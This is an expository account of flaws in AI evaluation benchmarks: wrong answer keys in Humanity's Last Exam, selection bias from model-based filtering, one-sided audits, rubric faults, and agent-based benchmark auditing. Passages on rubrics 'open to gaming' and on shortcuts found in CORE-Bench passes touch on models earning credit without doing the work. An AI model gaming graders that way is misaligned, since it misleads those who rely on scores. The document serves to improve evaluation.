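In July 2025, FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI tools for science, published an audit of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It found that about 29% of the answers were wrong or misleading according to published research (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). According to Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, FutureHouse checked the 321 questions without images using independent experts and an AI agent that searches the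 scientific literature. Peer-reviewed work directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation. Ríos attributes the high error rate to the rule for selecting questions.

The organisers replied with their own estimates. They had audited two samples of 200 questions, and between the audits they removed or revised questions of the kinds that had caused problems, such as those relying on rounded numbers. They then reviewed a set of biology, chemistry and health questions in response to FutureHouse. The two sides' estimates differ partly because they counted different things as errors.

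| Source of the estimate | Questions | What counted as an error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse, reported by Ríos | Chemistry and biology, without images | Published research contradicts the answer | About 30% |
| Organisers, reported by Phan and colleagues | Sample of the whole exam | Expert reviewers disagree with the answer, after a rebuttal by its author | 15.4% |
| Organisers, reported by Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | The same | About 18% |
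| Organisers, reported by Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | A single expert disagrees | 25% |

Phan and colleagues argue that one reviewer is not enough, because in several cases one expert knew a crucial fact, such as a result in a decades-old paper, that others had missed. They add that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which a literature search can't confirm, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option.

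These are fair objections to counting every contradiction as a wrong key. But an answer that rests on someone's unpublished experiment is hard for others to verify, and the contributors who defended their questions had an interest in keeping them. An expert who accepts a rebuttal may have learned something or may just have given in. If a single dissent is enough to count a key as wrong, the organisers' own figure rises to 25%, so the dispute is largely about how much evidence to require. Both sides found a substantial problem, since even 15.4% of 2,500 questions is 385, although a sample of 200 leaves a margin of about five percentage points either way.

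Some questions don't fit either side's definition of a wrong answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of models' reasoning on the exam's physics questions, describes one about metal fatigue. The solver has to assume a maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer is based on 10 million, but one million is an equally standard choice, and a model that uses it is marked wrong. Zhai and colleagues reviewed all 2,500 questions and could certify only 668 without changes.

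The organisers also announced HLE-Rolling, a version they will update with corrections and new questions. The original benchmark stays unchanged, but scores on different versions will not be directly comparable.

When the exam came out, the wrong keys hardly affected scores, because the best model in the paper answered only 13.4% of the questions correctly. They matter much more now. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* reports on 98 of the exam's physics questions that GPT-5.6-Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, failed on every attempt. Physicists blamed the question or its key in 86 cases, the grader in four and the model in only eight. Each question had just one reviewer, so the organisers' objection applies here too, but a great many reviewers would have to be wrong to reverse the result.

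### Selection against particular models

Filtering also distorts comparisons between models, even if every key is correct. Suppose that models A and B each solve 60 of 100 questions. Both solve the same 50, each solves another 10 alone, and neither solves the remaining 30. If a developer keeps only the 40 questions that A fails, A scores 0% and B scores 25%, although they did equally well on the full set.

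In practice the gap is smaller, because models' answers vary between attempts. A model can fail a question during filtering and answer it correctly later, which is why the models Phan and colleagues used as filters still scored between 2.7% and 8% on the finished exam. The organisers therefore warn that small changes in scores near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem in OpenAI's FrontierScience benchmark. Question writers had to change any short-answer question that OpenAI's internal models answered correctly, and they discarded or substantially changed any research question on which the models scored highly. Wang and colleagues therefore expect the benchmark to be biased against these models.

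On the short-answer track, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 77% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 76%. If GPT-5.2 resembles the internal models used to filter the questions, its real lead may be larger than one point. Correcting for this requires knowing which questions the filter removed and how the other models would have done on them.

A company that selects questions its own models get wrong puts itself at a disadvantage. This is better than giving itself an advantage, but it makes other companies' good scores harder to interpret. A rival's model may score well because it is more capable, or only because it has different weaknesses.

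### Checking failures but not passes

Because reviewers mostly investigate failures, their corrections tend to be one-sided. They fix false rejections but leave false acceptances in place.

Suppose a model does 70 of 100 tasks correctly. The grader wrongly fails six of these and wrongly passes six of the other 30, so the score is 70%, which happens to be right. A team then reviews every answer marked wrong and corrects the six false rejections. The score rises to 76%, although the model still does only 70 tasks correctly.

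Guo's work on ImageNet-Hard shows how large this effect can be. Guo first corrected the labels by accepting any object that the annotators had found in the image, as well as the original label. This could only turn failures into passes, and it raised the best model's score from 62.5% to 70.5%. Guo then accepted only objects that were actually in the image, and left out images with no object from ImageNet's categories. The model still gained points for correct answers previously marked wrong, but it lost 13% of its original successes because it had named objects that weren't there. Its score rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, a change that could be due to chance.

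The physics audit was similarly one-sided. To save experts' time, it covered only the Humanity's Last Exam questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt in a separate set of runs. Experts removed 86 faulty questions from the set of 202, leaving 116, and the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Removing any 86 questions on which a model scored zero would raise its score from 47.3% to 82.3%, whether or not the questions were faulty. Removing them was still justified if they were faulty. But nobody checked the 104 questions outside the audit, so any wrong keys that the model had matched stayed in.

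Choosing which questions to audit based on one model's failures may also favor that model. GPT-5.6-Sol, Anthropic's Fable 5 and the open model Kimi K3 all scored about 47% before the audit, and 78.7%, 75.7% and 72.8% after it. GPT-5.6-Sol, whose failures the experts had examined, gained the most. Checking only its failures would produce this pattern, but GPT-5.6-Sol may simply be better on sound questions.

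Checking only the answers marked wrong can make a grader look more reliable than it is. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Fable 5.2 audited every question-model pair with a failure and flagged only 3% of the 5,552 answers marked wrong, or about 170, as possibly right. This is good evidence that the grader rarely rejects correct answers. But the benchmark had 58,752 runs in total. If the grader had wrongly accepted just 1% of the other 53,000 or so, it would have made over 500 errors that this audit could not find.

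*Beyond Accuracy* reviewed only questions that at most one model got right, so its review would have missed any wrong answer key that two or more models matched.

### Ways to limit the distortion

The most direct remedy for one-sided checking is to inspect a random sample of passes as closely as the failures. Nadgir and colleagues found the shortcuts in CORE-Bench by reviewing passes as well as failures. Even if every inspected pass is sound, the sample must include about 300 passes to show that the true rate of false acceptances is probably below 1%.

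If reviewers are equally thorough, verifying answer keys after filtering lowers the share of wrong keys as much as verifying them before, and it requires fewer checks. Suppose reviewers in the invented example catch 80% of the wrong keys. If they work before the filter, 100 wrong keys remain, of which 98 survive the filter, and the final share is 98 out of 1,998, or 4.9%. If they work after the filter, they reduce 490 wrong keys to 98, and the share is again 4.9%, but they check only 2,390 questions instead of 10,000.

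On arithmetic alone, a developer might as well verify answer keys after filtering. But if the keys are unverified during filtering, reviewers may take a model's failure as a sign that a question is hard when the key is actually wrong. Trial runs with verified keys also measure models' abilities more accurately. A compromise that requires less checking is to verify a random sample of drafts first, use Guo's formula to estimate how many wrong keys will end up among the kept questions, and then decide how thoroughly to check those questions. Any question that its author edits to make it harder needs checking again.

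A benchmark can stay hard after verification. Guo took 5,735 ImageNet images that at least 50 of 66 classifiers had failed, and kept the 444 that were correctly labeled and showed a single labeled object according to two independent relabelings. Another 36 classifiers, not used in the filtering, scored 22% on all 5,735 images and 44% on the verified ones.

Those 36 classifiers also illustrate how filtering with one group of models and ranking another avoids selection against particular models. This is easier for a university than for an AI company that wants to test its own products. The filtering models should come from several developers, since models from the same developer tend to behave alike.

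Finally, a developer can log every discarded task and the reason for discarding it, so that others can estimate the bias. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) does this for problems that models consistently fail. Before counting such a problem as evidence of a limit on models' ability, the paper checks whether the model's numbers would match the key if they were reordered, changed in sign or converted to other units. It also checks whether the disagreement comes from a different reading of the question or from differences between published formulas. Only three problems passed every check. The paper excludes the others and releases them with the reasons.

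## Writing and refining rubrics

Any line of a rubric can be faulty, just as an answer key or a hidden test can be. Faults in rubrics are easy to overlook because a response that unfairly loses a few points still gets a plausible score.

### From criteria to a score

The score is the total weight of the criteria that a response meets, divided by the maximum:

score = Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and yᵢ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. Some rubrics also have criteria with negative weights, which penalise unwanted behaviour. The maximum is then the sum of the positive weights alone.

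With a pass mark, only the total score matters. FrontierScience's research track requires 7 points out of 10, so a response can miss the most important criterion and still pass if that criterion is worth three points or less. A single model, GPT-5, judges responses on all the criteria.

COMPOSITE-STEM uses AsymmetryZero, a grading scheme that Waters and colleagues helped develop earlier. Each criterion has its own weight and is graded by either exact match or a vote of language-model judges, so one rubric can combine both methods. Each criterion graded by vote also has its own instruction. Each of the five judges receives this instruction with the task and the response, then returns a pass or a fail with an optional reason. The software rescales the weights to total 100, so scores are comparable between a task with one criterion and a task with 40.

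A majority vote works well when judges' errors are independent. If five such judges each get 10% of verdicts wrong, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. But voting can't make up for an ambiguous criterion, because all five judges may choose the reading its author didn't intend.

The rule for combining criteria can change which model ranks higher. *OfficeTown* counts a task as passed only if the response meets every required criterion that applies, but it also reports a weighted average. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 50.7% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Terra passed 39.4%, but Terra had the higher weighted average, 76.1 to 67.5. Claude is therefore the better model unless the user can finish incomplete work.

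Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *PPT-EVAL*, a benchmark of 120 PowerPoint tasks, use a rule between these two. They divide criteria into critical and non-critical ones and compute

score = max(0, C − 0.3 × (1 − N)),

where C and N are the average scores on the critical and non-critical criteria. A response that meets half of the critical criteria and none of the others scores 0.2. One that meets only the non-critical criteria scores 0, so an agent can't earn points by leaving the rest of the slides tidy. An earlier benchmark, Mind2Web 2, gave 0 whenever any critical criterion scored 0, and Gandhi and colleagues found that this often erased real progress.

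### Nine ways a rubric can fail

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed list of rubric faults, the Rubric Failure Taxonomy (RIFT), based on 255 expert annotations of 85 rubrics. A language model grouped the experts' first complaints into categories, and the experts revised the categories over several rounds until they found no new kinds of fault in new rubrics.

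| Fault | Example | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective wording | A summary must be "clear and sufficiently detailed" | Verdict depends on the judge |
| Ungrounded check | Totals for 30 invoices must be correct, but the rubric doesn't give them | Verdict depends on the judge |
| Several demands in one criterion | One ten-point item requires a summary to be clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise and engaging | No credit for partial success |
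| Missing criterion | The task requires a 200-word email with a subject line, but the rubric covers only tone and grammar | False acceptance |
| Rigidity | Code must use one particular library when others would work | False rejection |
| Redundancy | Clear writing, clarity of prose and ease of understanding earn five points each | One quality counts three times |
| Openness to gaming | A recommendation earns full marks for listing ten pros and ten cons, however poor | False acceptance |
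| Wrong objective | A haiku about winter must include academic citations | False rejection |
| Wrong weights | A decision memo earns 15 points for its filename, headings and one figure, and one point for the decision | False acceptance |

A memo that left out the decision would score 15 out of 16, or 94%, on the last of these rubrics. Each of the rubric's criteria is reasonable by itself, so a reviewer who reads them one at a time might approve them all.

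The first two faults look alike but need different repairs. Subjective wording needs a definition, such as a list of what a clear summary includes. An ungrounded check needs an answer or a source, which usually only the task author can supply.

The boundaries between categories aren't always clear. The guide for annotators gives rigidity and wrong objectives a single definition, but the paper's experiment treats them separately. The guide also mentions self-contradictory rubrics and rubrics too generic to tell responses apart, but neither is among the nine categories.

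### An experiment with damaged rubrics

Aich and colleagues tested whether measurements of a rubric's content can reveal these faults before anyone uses it to grade. They took 60 rubrics by human experts, half from Terminal-Bench and half from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional work. For each rubric, they made eight copies and introduced a different one of the nine faults into half the criteria of each copy, producing 480 variants. For 15 of the rubrics, they also made versions with a quarter and three quarters of the criteria damaged, bringing the total to 720. A Claude Sonnet model rewrote the criteria, and GPT-5.5 made the judgements used in the measurements.

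They computed 17 measures, or quality signals, for each rubric. The most useful one is the content validity ratio, which Charles Lawshe introduced in 1975 for personnel tests. Each member of a panel says whether a criterion is essential. If nₑ of N members say yes, the ratio is

CVR = (nₑ − N/2) / (N/2).

With five panel members, the score is 1 if all of them call the criterion essential, 0.2 if three do and −1 if none do. The "expert panel" in Aich and colleagues' paper consists of five personas played by GPT-5.5, such as a cardiologist and a documentation auditor for a task about emergency heart care.

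Other signals count the criteria, measure how relevant they are to the task's objectives, or detect pairs with very similar meanings. The table shows the signals that responded most clearly when half the criteria were damaged. The effect size is the average change from the clean rubric, in standard deviations. An effect of 0.8 or more in either direction usually counts as large.

| Damage | Clearest signals | Effect size |
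|---|---|---|
| Openness to gaming | Panel finds criteria less essential | −2.83 |
| Rigidity | Panel finds criteria less essential | −2.04 |
| Wrong objective | Panel finds criteria less essential | −1.85 |
| Redundancy | More criteria; more pairs with similar meanings | +2.30; +0.64 |
| Several demands in one criterion | Fewer criteria; higher average relevance | −2.47; +1.50 |
| Missing criteria | Fewer criteria | −2.30 |
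| Subjective wording | Slightly lower relevance | Small |
| Ungrounded checks | Slightly lower relevance | At most 0.32 in size |

The panel's votes also indicated how serious the damage was, since the average ratio fell further when Aich and colleagues opened more criteria to gaming. A panel of three other models, two from Anthropic and one from Google, gave similar effect sizes, so the votes don't depend on one model's habits.

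Some of the other signals are less impressive than their effect sizes suggest. For example, the number of criteria falls when half of them are deleted, but a reviewer with a new rubric has no clean version to compare it with. Aich and colleagues acknowledge that using the signals in practice would require norms from a large population of rubrics.

This also complicates their main comparison. A simple statistical classifier that used all 17 signals identified the type of damage in 75.0% of cases, against 12.5% by chance. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the task and the rubric, was right in 56.7% of cases. But the classifier used the differences between the clean and damaged versions, and Claude never saw the clean version.

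Claude blamed a wrong objective far too often and recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. Some of these alarms may have been justified, because nobody had shown that the experts' rubrics were free of faults. More worryingly, Claude identified none of the 60 rubrics with ungrounded checks. The signals hardly changed for these rubrics either, so a person should check that every factual criterion gives the answer or where to find it.

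In these results, merging two criteria makes grading worse but raises the average relevance, because the merged criterion touches on more of the task. Automatically optimising rubrics for high average relevance will therefore tend to produce long criteria with several demands.

### Criteria with the wrong weights

The ninth fault changes the weights of a rubric's criteria but not their text, so Aich and colleagues tested it separately. They made 105 variants of 35 rubrics by moving weight away from the criteria that the panel considered essential. Those criteria had 72% of the weight on average in the undamaged rubrics and 8% in the most heavily damaged variants. Sixteen of the 17 signals didn't change, but measures that compare the weights with the panel's votes did.

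The same comparison suggested that experts sometimes get weights wrong on their own. Aich and colleagues report "backwards" weights in 10 of the 48 original rubrics for which this could be calculated, meaning that heavier criteria tended to be the ones the panel considered less essential.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. The average rank correlation between weights and votes was only 0.195, and with about 15 criteria per rubric, chance typically shifts a correlation by about 0.27 in either direction. Even if every rubric had a true correlation of 0.195, roughly a quarter would come out negative, slightly more than the 10 in 48. Chance is less likely to explain the low average, but that could mean either that experts choose weights poorly or that five personas of one model judge importance poorly.

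Aich and colleagues also found that a response that fails only the lowest-weighted essential criterion keeps 95% of the score on average. This is partly because the rubrics are long: failing any one of 20 equally weighted criteria lowers the score by only 5%. Long rubrics therefore need another way to enforce their core requirements, such as Gandhi and colleagues' critical criteria.

The results from *OfficeTown* show why this is necessary. The experts defined a critical failure as one that makes the work essentially unusable. GPT-6 Astra, the best model tested, met on average 88.8% of a task's critical requirements by weight, but it missed at least one in 84 of the 404 tasks that had such requirements (21%).

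### How experts refine a rubric

In the review loop of *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, a language model checks each criterion against a list of known faults and gives a short reason for every flag. Reviewers use the flags only to decide where to look first, and an expert decides what to change. The benchmark's developers found that human authors wrote good questions and answers but needed two or three rounds to produce criteria that a judge could apply one at a time.

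Many of the faults show only when a criterion is read without the reference answer. "States downloads should be blocked" makes sense beside that answer, but a judge who sees only the criterion can't tell which downloads or where. The revised version specifies downloads of sensitive documents on devices that don't comply with the security policy. Another criterion required the response to define the attack surface "properly". The revised version gives the expected content instead, which is that any device that can log in to the organisation's resources is part of the attack surface.

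The developers deleted criteria about form, such as a requirement to begin with an introductory paragraph, because these belong in the instruction. They also deleted criteria that repeated the question. One gave credit for stating that a board had three members, a fact already in the question.

Some faults remained, including two in a published example from the benchmark about the purchase of an invented company. The question gives the company's revenue as $1.5 billion, and the first criterion gives credit for restating it as $1,500 million. The question also gives a profit margin of 28%, so the only correct figure for earnings is $420 million, but another criterion accepts anything between $400 million and $440 million. A response with a small arithmetic error could therefore pass.

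Merging criteria can also change what a rubric requires. Two criteria limited untrusted devices and unmanaged devices to viewing documents. After the merge, one criterion covered "untrusted or unmanaged devices". The benchmark's instructions let judges give credit for meeting one part of a criterion that uses "or", so a response that mentions only untrusted devices might now get full credit.

To reduce the influence of any one author's approach, the developers wrote some rubrics independently of the reference answer and derived others from it. For a third group, one organisation wrote the question and answer and another wrote the rubric. An outsider is more likely to consider what any good response needs instead of turning the original author's answer into a checklist.

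In *OfficeTown*, one language model drafted the rubrics and a second reviewed them. Then 71 experts reviewed 32,274 criteria and made 3,842 recommendations to edit, remove, merge or split them, about 12 per 100 criteria. They also rated each criterion's importance as critical, major, minor or optional.

The candidate tasks had about 31 criteria each. At a rate of 12%, if the recommendations had fallen at random on different criteria, 98% of the rubrics would have received at least one. The recommendations were probably concentrated in fewer rubrics, and the records don't show how many recommendations the developers adopted. The 12% rate measures how often experts wanted a change, which may differ from how often a criterion was wrong.

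Gandhi and colleagues report that experts had to correct over 81% of the rubrics that language models drafted. Six people spent about 150 hours on the 120 rubrics, or about an hour and a quarter per rubric. They revised the drafts, then reviewed one another's work.

The reviewers' corrections cover several of the RIFT faults. One task was to give a slide a three-column layout, rearrange the content to fit and add a column comparing two eye conditions. The draft rubric checked only the layout setting, so an agent could pass without touching the text. Another task was to replace the word "Liability" with "Debt" throughout a presentation. The draft gave no credit unless every instance was replaced, and the reviewers changed it to give credit in proportion to the number replaced. For a task about a light-blue background, the draft used fragile code to measure colours, and the reviewers replaced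 the code with a model that checks the slide visually.

In medicine, *MedDialogRubrics* (Gong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses models for even more of the work. One model proposes questions that a doctor should ask a patient, based on clinical guidelines, and a second scores the proposals. Rejected sets go back for revision, and clinicians review those that pass. This makes it practical to write more than 60,000 criteria for 5,200 invented patients. But clinicians who mainly filter a finished list may be less likely to notice an important question that no model proposed.

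### One criterion in three steps

The following example is invented. The instruction is: "An American household buys a $1,000 entertainment system directly from a Chinese manufacturer, and nothing else changes. Explain the effect on US GDP." As in the MMLU question with the wrong key, GDP stays the same. The rubric has one criterion, worth 10 points, and the pass mark is 7:

> Explains the effect on GDP clearly and in sufficient detail.

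Response A is short and correct: "GDP does not change. Consumption goes up by $1,000, but so do imports." Response B is a polished page that defines every component of GDP. It says that consumption rises by $1,000 and net exports fall by $1,000, but wrongly concludes that GDP falls because imports count against it.

A judge could easily fail A for lack of detail and pass B. The first step is to replace the subjective wording with the expected content:

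> States that consumption rises by $1,000, net exports fall by $1,000 and GDP does not change.

B now fails because of its conclusion. But a judge who reads literally also fails A, which never mentions net exports. The second step splits the criterion into its three requirements, weighted equally. Each response meets two of them, so the right answer and the wrong one both score 6.7.

The third step is to put most of the weight on the conclusion and accept an equivalent statement about trade:

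The rubric gives 6 points for stating that GDP does not change, 2 points for stating that consumption rises by $1,000, and 2 points for stating either that net exports fall by $1,000 or that imports rise by $1,000.

| Version of the rubric | Response A (right) | Response B (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 |
| After step 1: expected content | 0 | 0 |
| After step 2: three criteria | 6.7 | 6.7 |
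| After step 3: new weights, equivalent wording | 10 | 4 |

Only the final version passes A and fails B. It also fails a bare guess that GDP doesn't change, which earns 6 points, one short of the pass mark.

### Testing a rubric before use

The two responses in this example are a small test of the rubric because their quality is known in advance. Gandhi and colleagues ran a larger test of this kind on 30 of their tasks. For each task, annotators made two to four versions of the slides, ranging from no progress to perfect completion. The researchers then checked whether each version's rubric score fell in the expected range.

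| Quality of the attempt | Expected score | Scores in the expected range |
|---|---|---|
| No progress | 0 | 100% |
| Some progress | Above 0, below 0.5 | 44% |
| Significant progress | At least 0.5, below 1 | 62% |
| Perfect completion | 1 | 89% |

The rubrics identified failed attempts well and successful ones fairly well, but they often put partial progress in the wrong half of the scale. They were better at ranking attempts than at placing them on the scale. Kendall's τ, which compares how many pairs of attempts two rankings put in the same order with how many they put in the opposite order, was 0.77 out of a possible 1.

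The figure for perfect attempts matters most for the benchmark's success rate, because an agent succeeds only if it scores exactly 1. The best agent that worked through PowerPoint's own interface, based on Claude Opus 4.5, had a success rate of 45%. If the rubrics wrongly rejected 11% of its perfect work and accepted no imperfect work, its true success rate would be about 51%.

The real distortion is probably smaller, because some mismatches were the annotators' mistakes, such as editing the wrong slide. Others were matters of taste or errors by the judge. In one case the judge model mistook a farmer emoji for a king and objected that a king was a poor symbol of a classless society.

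After the test, Gandhi and colleagues fixed the problems it exposed, so the 30 sampled rubrics should now be better than they were when tested. The other 90 didn't go through this test, although reviewers had tried them on partly finished work while revising them. The annotators who made the attempts had also helped write the rubrics and knew what the rubrics were meant to reward, so outsiders' attempts might have exposed more problems.

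A separate check is whether the judges apply the criteria as experts would. The three judges in *Office Comprehension Benchmark* are fairly consistent with one another. Any two reach the full panel's verdict on 78–89% of criteria, with a kappa between 0.58 and 0.77. Regrading the same responses changed a model's overall score little, with a standard deviation below 0.2 percentage points.

Neither result shows that the verdicts are right, and the developers acknowledge that they haven't compared the judges with people. The judges also never see the source document, so if a criterion contains a wrong figure, they will consistently reject responses with the correct one. To test for this, an expert who has the document could grade a sample of responses without seeing the judges' verdicts, then calculate kappa for each criterion. Low agreement on a single criterion would suggest a problem with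 its wording or content, while low agreement on many would suggest a problem with the judge.

A check that takes less effort is to rescore with a different judge model. When Gandhi and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 4 with GPT-4.1 on tasks that needed visual judgement, 78% of scores stayed within 0.1 of the original. Reviewers looking for vague criteria can start with the other 22%.

### How finely to split criteria

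Benchmarks vary widely in how many criteria they use per task. COMPOSITE-STEM averages 2.6, *OfficeTown* about 12, and the expert questions in *Office Comprehension Benchmark* about 45. The number varies partly because tasks differ in size and partly because developers differ in what they count as one criterion.

The main argument for splitting criteria is that a judge has to give each one a single verdict. If a criterion contains two claims and the response makes only one, some judges will pass it and others won't. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* split a criterion that gave two reasons why injecting carbon dioxide underground counts for little as carbon removal: the gas may not stay stored for long, and companies usually inject it to extract more oil. A response that gives only one of these reasons now gets half the credit.

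Splitting a criterion also changes the weights unless someone adjusts the points. Suppose a rubric has four criteria worth one point each, and its author splits one into three. If each new criterion is also worth one point, that part of the task grows from 25% of the score to 50%. Making each of the three worth a third of a point keeps the original balance.

The same problem can affect a whole benchmark. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* adds up all criteria across its questions, so a question with 90 criteria counts twice as much as one with 45. Counting every question equally did not change the order of the three models.

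When criteria are split finely, a response can also lose points many times for one mistake. The question about buying a company has 49 criteria, and many of its figures depend on earlier ones. A response with the wrong earnings will usually have the wrong tax, profit and cash flow as well, even if every later step is sound. Aich and colleagues don't regard such criteria as redundant, since each measures something different. But a rubric could reduce the repeated penalties by giving credit for a correct method applied to a wrong earlier figure.

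Some criteria have little value on their own. Equal weights failed in the GDP example because correct statements about consumption and trade are worth little if the conclusion is wrong. An author can keep such requirements together in one criterion, give the decisive requirement most of the weight, or mark it as critical.

The best level of detail also depends on the pass rule. When the score is an average over many criteria, a judge's occasional errors partly cancel out. But when a response must meet every criterion, one wrong rejection is enough to fail it, and longer lists make that more likely. If a judge has an independent 2% chance of wrongly rejecting each criterion that a response meets, a perfect response will fail a 12-criterion task 22% of the time and a 45-criterion task 60% of the time. A benchmark with an all-or-nothing rule therefore needs either a short list of required criteria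 or a very reliable judge.

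## AI agents as benchmark auditors

In 2026, several research groups used AI agents to look for benchmark faults that mostly take patience to find, rather than the expertise needed to decide whether a criterion is fair. An example is a grader that checks for a file not mentioned in the task's instruction.

### What an auditing agent does

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* describes one such tool, Auto Benchmark Audit (ABA), which uses two agents. The first downloads a benchmark's files and writes a script that converts every task to a common format, because benchmarks store their tasks in different ways. Each converted record contains the instruction and the reference answer, and lists where to find the grader, the reference solution and the environment. The second agent opens those files, compares them and reports any faults. It runs on Claude Opus 4.7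 and starts a new session for each task.

For each task, the auditor estimates whether at least three of five competent people in the field, given only the instruction, would produce work that the grader rejects. Under this test, a difficult task with a clear instruction has no fault, and neither does a vague task if the expected approach is standard in the field. A fault is minor if a competent person could work out what is missing with some deliberate effort. It is major if no amount of expertise could supply what is missing, or if the grader checks the wrong thing.

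Each finding includes the type of fault, its severity, the files that prove it, an explanation of why it matters and a proposed fix. For example, one Terminal-Bench task involves running Windows 3.11 in an emulator that accepts keystrokes from other programs. The tests look for the emulator's control channel only at `/tmp/qemu-monitor.sock`, a path the instruction doesn't give. ABA cited the relevant lines and proposed either adding the path to the instruction or having the tests search for the channel.

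The auditor can also catch content errors. One question in MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images, is about what kind of building a painting was made for, and the answer key lists a royal palace. ABA identified the painting as Fra Angelico's *Annunciation* in the convent of San Marco in Florence, so the right answer is a religious institution, and a human reviewer agreed.

### Reading files, reading runs and running solutions

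Auditors differ in the evidence they use.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The task's files | Mismatches between instruction, reference solution and grader | Faults that appear only when something runs |
| Recorded runs | Missing software, changed data, correct work that failed | Faults that no recorded run has reached |
| New solutions run through the grader | What the grader does with a particular response | Faults for which nobody wrote a test case |

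ABA can audit files alone or read recorded runs as well. On eight benchmarks audited both ways, adding the runs raised the share of tasks in which ABA found a major fault by an average of 8.5 percentage points. The audit of files alone identified as major only about 53% of the major faults found when ABA also read the runs.

The choice of runs also affects which grading errors an audit can find. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) used two language models to read 150 runs from five benchmarks in which agents operate websites and desktop software. Every run had a failing grade, so the audit could estimate false rejections but not false acceptances. *TestJack* (2026) can start from solutions that passed. One agent writes new tests to expose faults in those solutions, and a second checks each test against the instruction before keeping it, because otherwise the audit could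 add requirements that the instruction never stated.

### BenchGuard

Tu and colleagues used their own tool, BenchGuard, to find many of the ScienceAgentBench and BIXBench faults described earlier. In its basic form, BenchGuard sends a language model all of a task's files in a single request. In six phases, the model interprets the instruction, checks the reference solution, the grader, the instruction and the environment in turn, and then merges duplicate findings. Two findings count as one fault only if a single fix would resolve both.

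The ScienceAgentBench team confirmed 12 faults that BenchGuard had helped to find among the benchmark's 102 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, working alone from the files, detected 10 of them. This is weak evidence of how many faults the method overlooks, because the list of 12 came from Tu and colleagues' own audits.

BIXBench provides a fairer test. Experts had independently revised 17 of the 50 tasks in one subset, and Tu and colleagues divided these revisions into 24 issues. The best single model found 13 of them (54%), and five models together found 20 (83%). Requiring at least three of the five models to agree on an issue would have left only 11. The five audits cost $14.38 and took less than 12 minutes.

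But pooling five models also produced 383 findings on 50 tasks. Of these, 111 matched an expert's revision at least partly. Tu and colleagues sorted the other 272 and judged that 24 pointed to serious contradictions, in five distinct tasks. The rest were mostly complaints about scoring that gave no evidence of harm, objections to defensible scientific choices, and requests for information the agent already had. About a third of all findings pointed to a likely fault or came close to one. Sorting the findings took under an hour.

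All five models found that the reference program for one of the five tasks silently discards two samples, which the experts had missed. On another task, the experts had added a requirement to report a decimal instead of a percentage, although the grader accepted both. Only the experts noticed that the term "frequency ratio" in one question was ambiguous.

### Auto Benchmark Audit across 168 benchmarks

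ABA is the largest of these audits. It covers benchmarks cited in at least two of five recent model releases, and benchmarks from the 2025 benchmark track of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It examined 34,285 tasks, often a sample of 200 from each benchmark, using only the files. It reported major faults in 8,819 tasks (25.7%) and only minor faults in another 15.1%.

| Field | Benchmarks | Tasks audited | Major faults | Only minor faults |
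|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment | 22 | 3,900 | 42.2% | 15.7% |
| Medicine | 17 | 4,014 | 41.5% | 13.3% |
| Professional work | 8 | 1,160 | 38.4% | 24.4% |
| Science | 15 | 3,233 | 25.7% | 16.8% |
| Images and text | 37 | 8,330 | 24.7% | 13.3% |
| Agents and tool use | 23 | 3,337 | 20.6% | 20.3% |
| Retrieval | 8 | 2,210 | 17.1% | 21.1% |
| Coding | 24 | 5,041 | 14.1% | 14.2% |
| Mathematics | 14 | 3,060 | 13.2% | 8.1% |

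Mathematics questions usually have a definite answer and no environment, so fewer parts of them can be faulty. About 65% of the major faults in mathematics benchmarks were in the instructions. In safety and retrieval benchmarks, just over half of the faults were in the graders, which more often rely on LLM judges and rubrics.

The benchmarks behind these averages differ widely. ABA found no major faults in the 114 tasks of a benchmark about telecom customer service, but reported them in 115 of the 116 tasks of PrefCleanBench, in the safety group. In four of the 22 safety benchmarks, ABA reported major faults in at least 88% of tasks. These four account for nearly a third of the safety tasks with major faults, and without them the figure for safety would drop from 42% to about a third. When almost every task in a benchmark gets the same verdict, there is probably a single cause, such as a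 fault in the shared grader or a mistake by the agent that collected the files.

### How reliable the 25.7% is

ABA's developers checked its accuracy by comparing its findings with three lists of known faults and reviewing a sample by hand. The figures in brackets include partial matches, where ABA identified the right area but not the exact problem.

| Comparison | Known issues | Recall | Precision |
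|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes by Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers | 21 | 67% (81%) | 58% (71%) |
| Experts' revisions to BIXBench | 24 | 63% (79%) | 50% (71%) |
| Confirmed faults in ScienceAgentBench | 12 | 83% (92%) | 41% (52%) |
| Manual review of 56 major findings | None | None | 73% (91%) |

The Terminal-Bench comparison is the most convincing, because the maintainers chose their fixes without seeing the audit. But it used recorded runs, so it doesn't directly measure the file-only audit behind the 25.7%. The list of 21 issues also leaves out four tasks where the maintainers changed only resource limits or the reference solution. ABA missed all four, and counting each as an issue would lower its recall from 67% to 56%.

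The lists of known faults are incomplete, which lowers measured precision because some correct findings count as false alarms. The developers reviewed 11 findings on seven Terminal-Bench tasks that the maintainers had left unchanged, and confirmed eight. For the two scientific benchmarks, the developers calculated precision only on tasks already known to be faulty, which raises the figure by excluding false alarms on sound tasks.

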